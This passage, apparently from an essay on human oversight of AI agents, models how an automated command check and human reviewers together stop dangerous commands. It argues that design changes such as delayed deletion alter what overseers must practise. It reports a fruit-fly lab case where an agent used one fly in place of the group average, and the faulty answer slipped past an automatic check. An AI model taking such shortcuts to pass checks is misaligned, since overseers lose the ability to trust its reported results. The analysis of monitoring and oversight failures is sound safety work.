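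Anthropic's figures give an idea of how a checking system and a person might work together. Its automated check blocked 89 percent of dangerous commands, while people refused 13.6 percent. Suppose that training raised the second figure to 50 percent, which is purely an assumption, and that the person reviewed everything the check let through. Out of 1,000 dangerous commands, this many would go ahead:

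| | Untrained person | Trained person |
|---|---|---|
| No automated check | 864 | 500 |
| With the automated check | 95 | 55 |

Adding the check helps far more than training the person. With the check in place, training still prevents about 40 percent of the remaining harm, but this estimate is probably too high. A command that gets past the check may also look harmless to a person. The check also makes dangerous commands about nine times rarer among those the person sees, and people miss a larger share of dangerous commands when they are rare.

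In the fruit fly laboratory, an agent's faulty analysis would have passed an automatic check. The agent was supposed to calculate each fly's average speed with a light on and off, then average the results across the flies. Instead, it used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had reached its answer, which took someone who knew how the analysis should be done.

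The main reply to those who would rely on design alone is that somebody still has to deal with the failures the safeguards miss, and those will tend to be rarer and harder to recognise. Bainbridge made the same argument about industrial plants. Passi and Singh expect highly reliable agents to be harder to oversee in some ways, because people become complacent.

Better design also changes what overseers need to practise. If the shop kept deleted tables for 48 hours, as Railway now does with deleted volumes, the engineer would no longer have to react within seconds. They would have two days to discover that the new database was the wrong one, and would need to know how to restore the old tables. The shop should add that delay before it pays for a simulator. It should then spend less training time on fast reactions and more on finding silent faults and repairing the damage.
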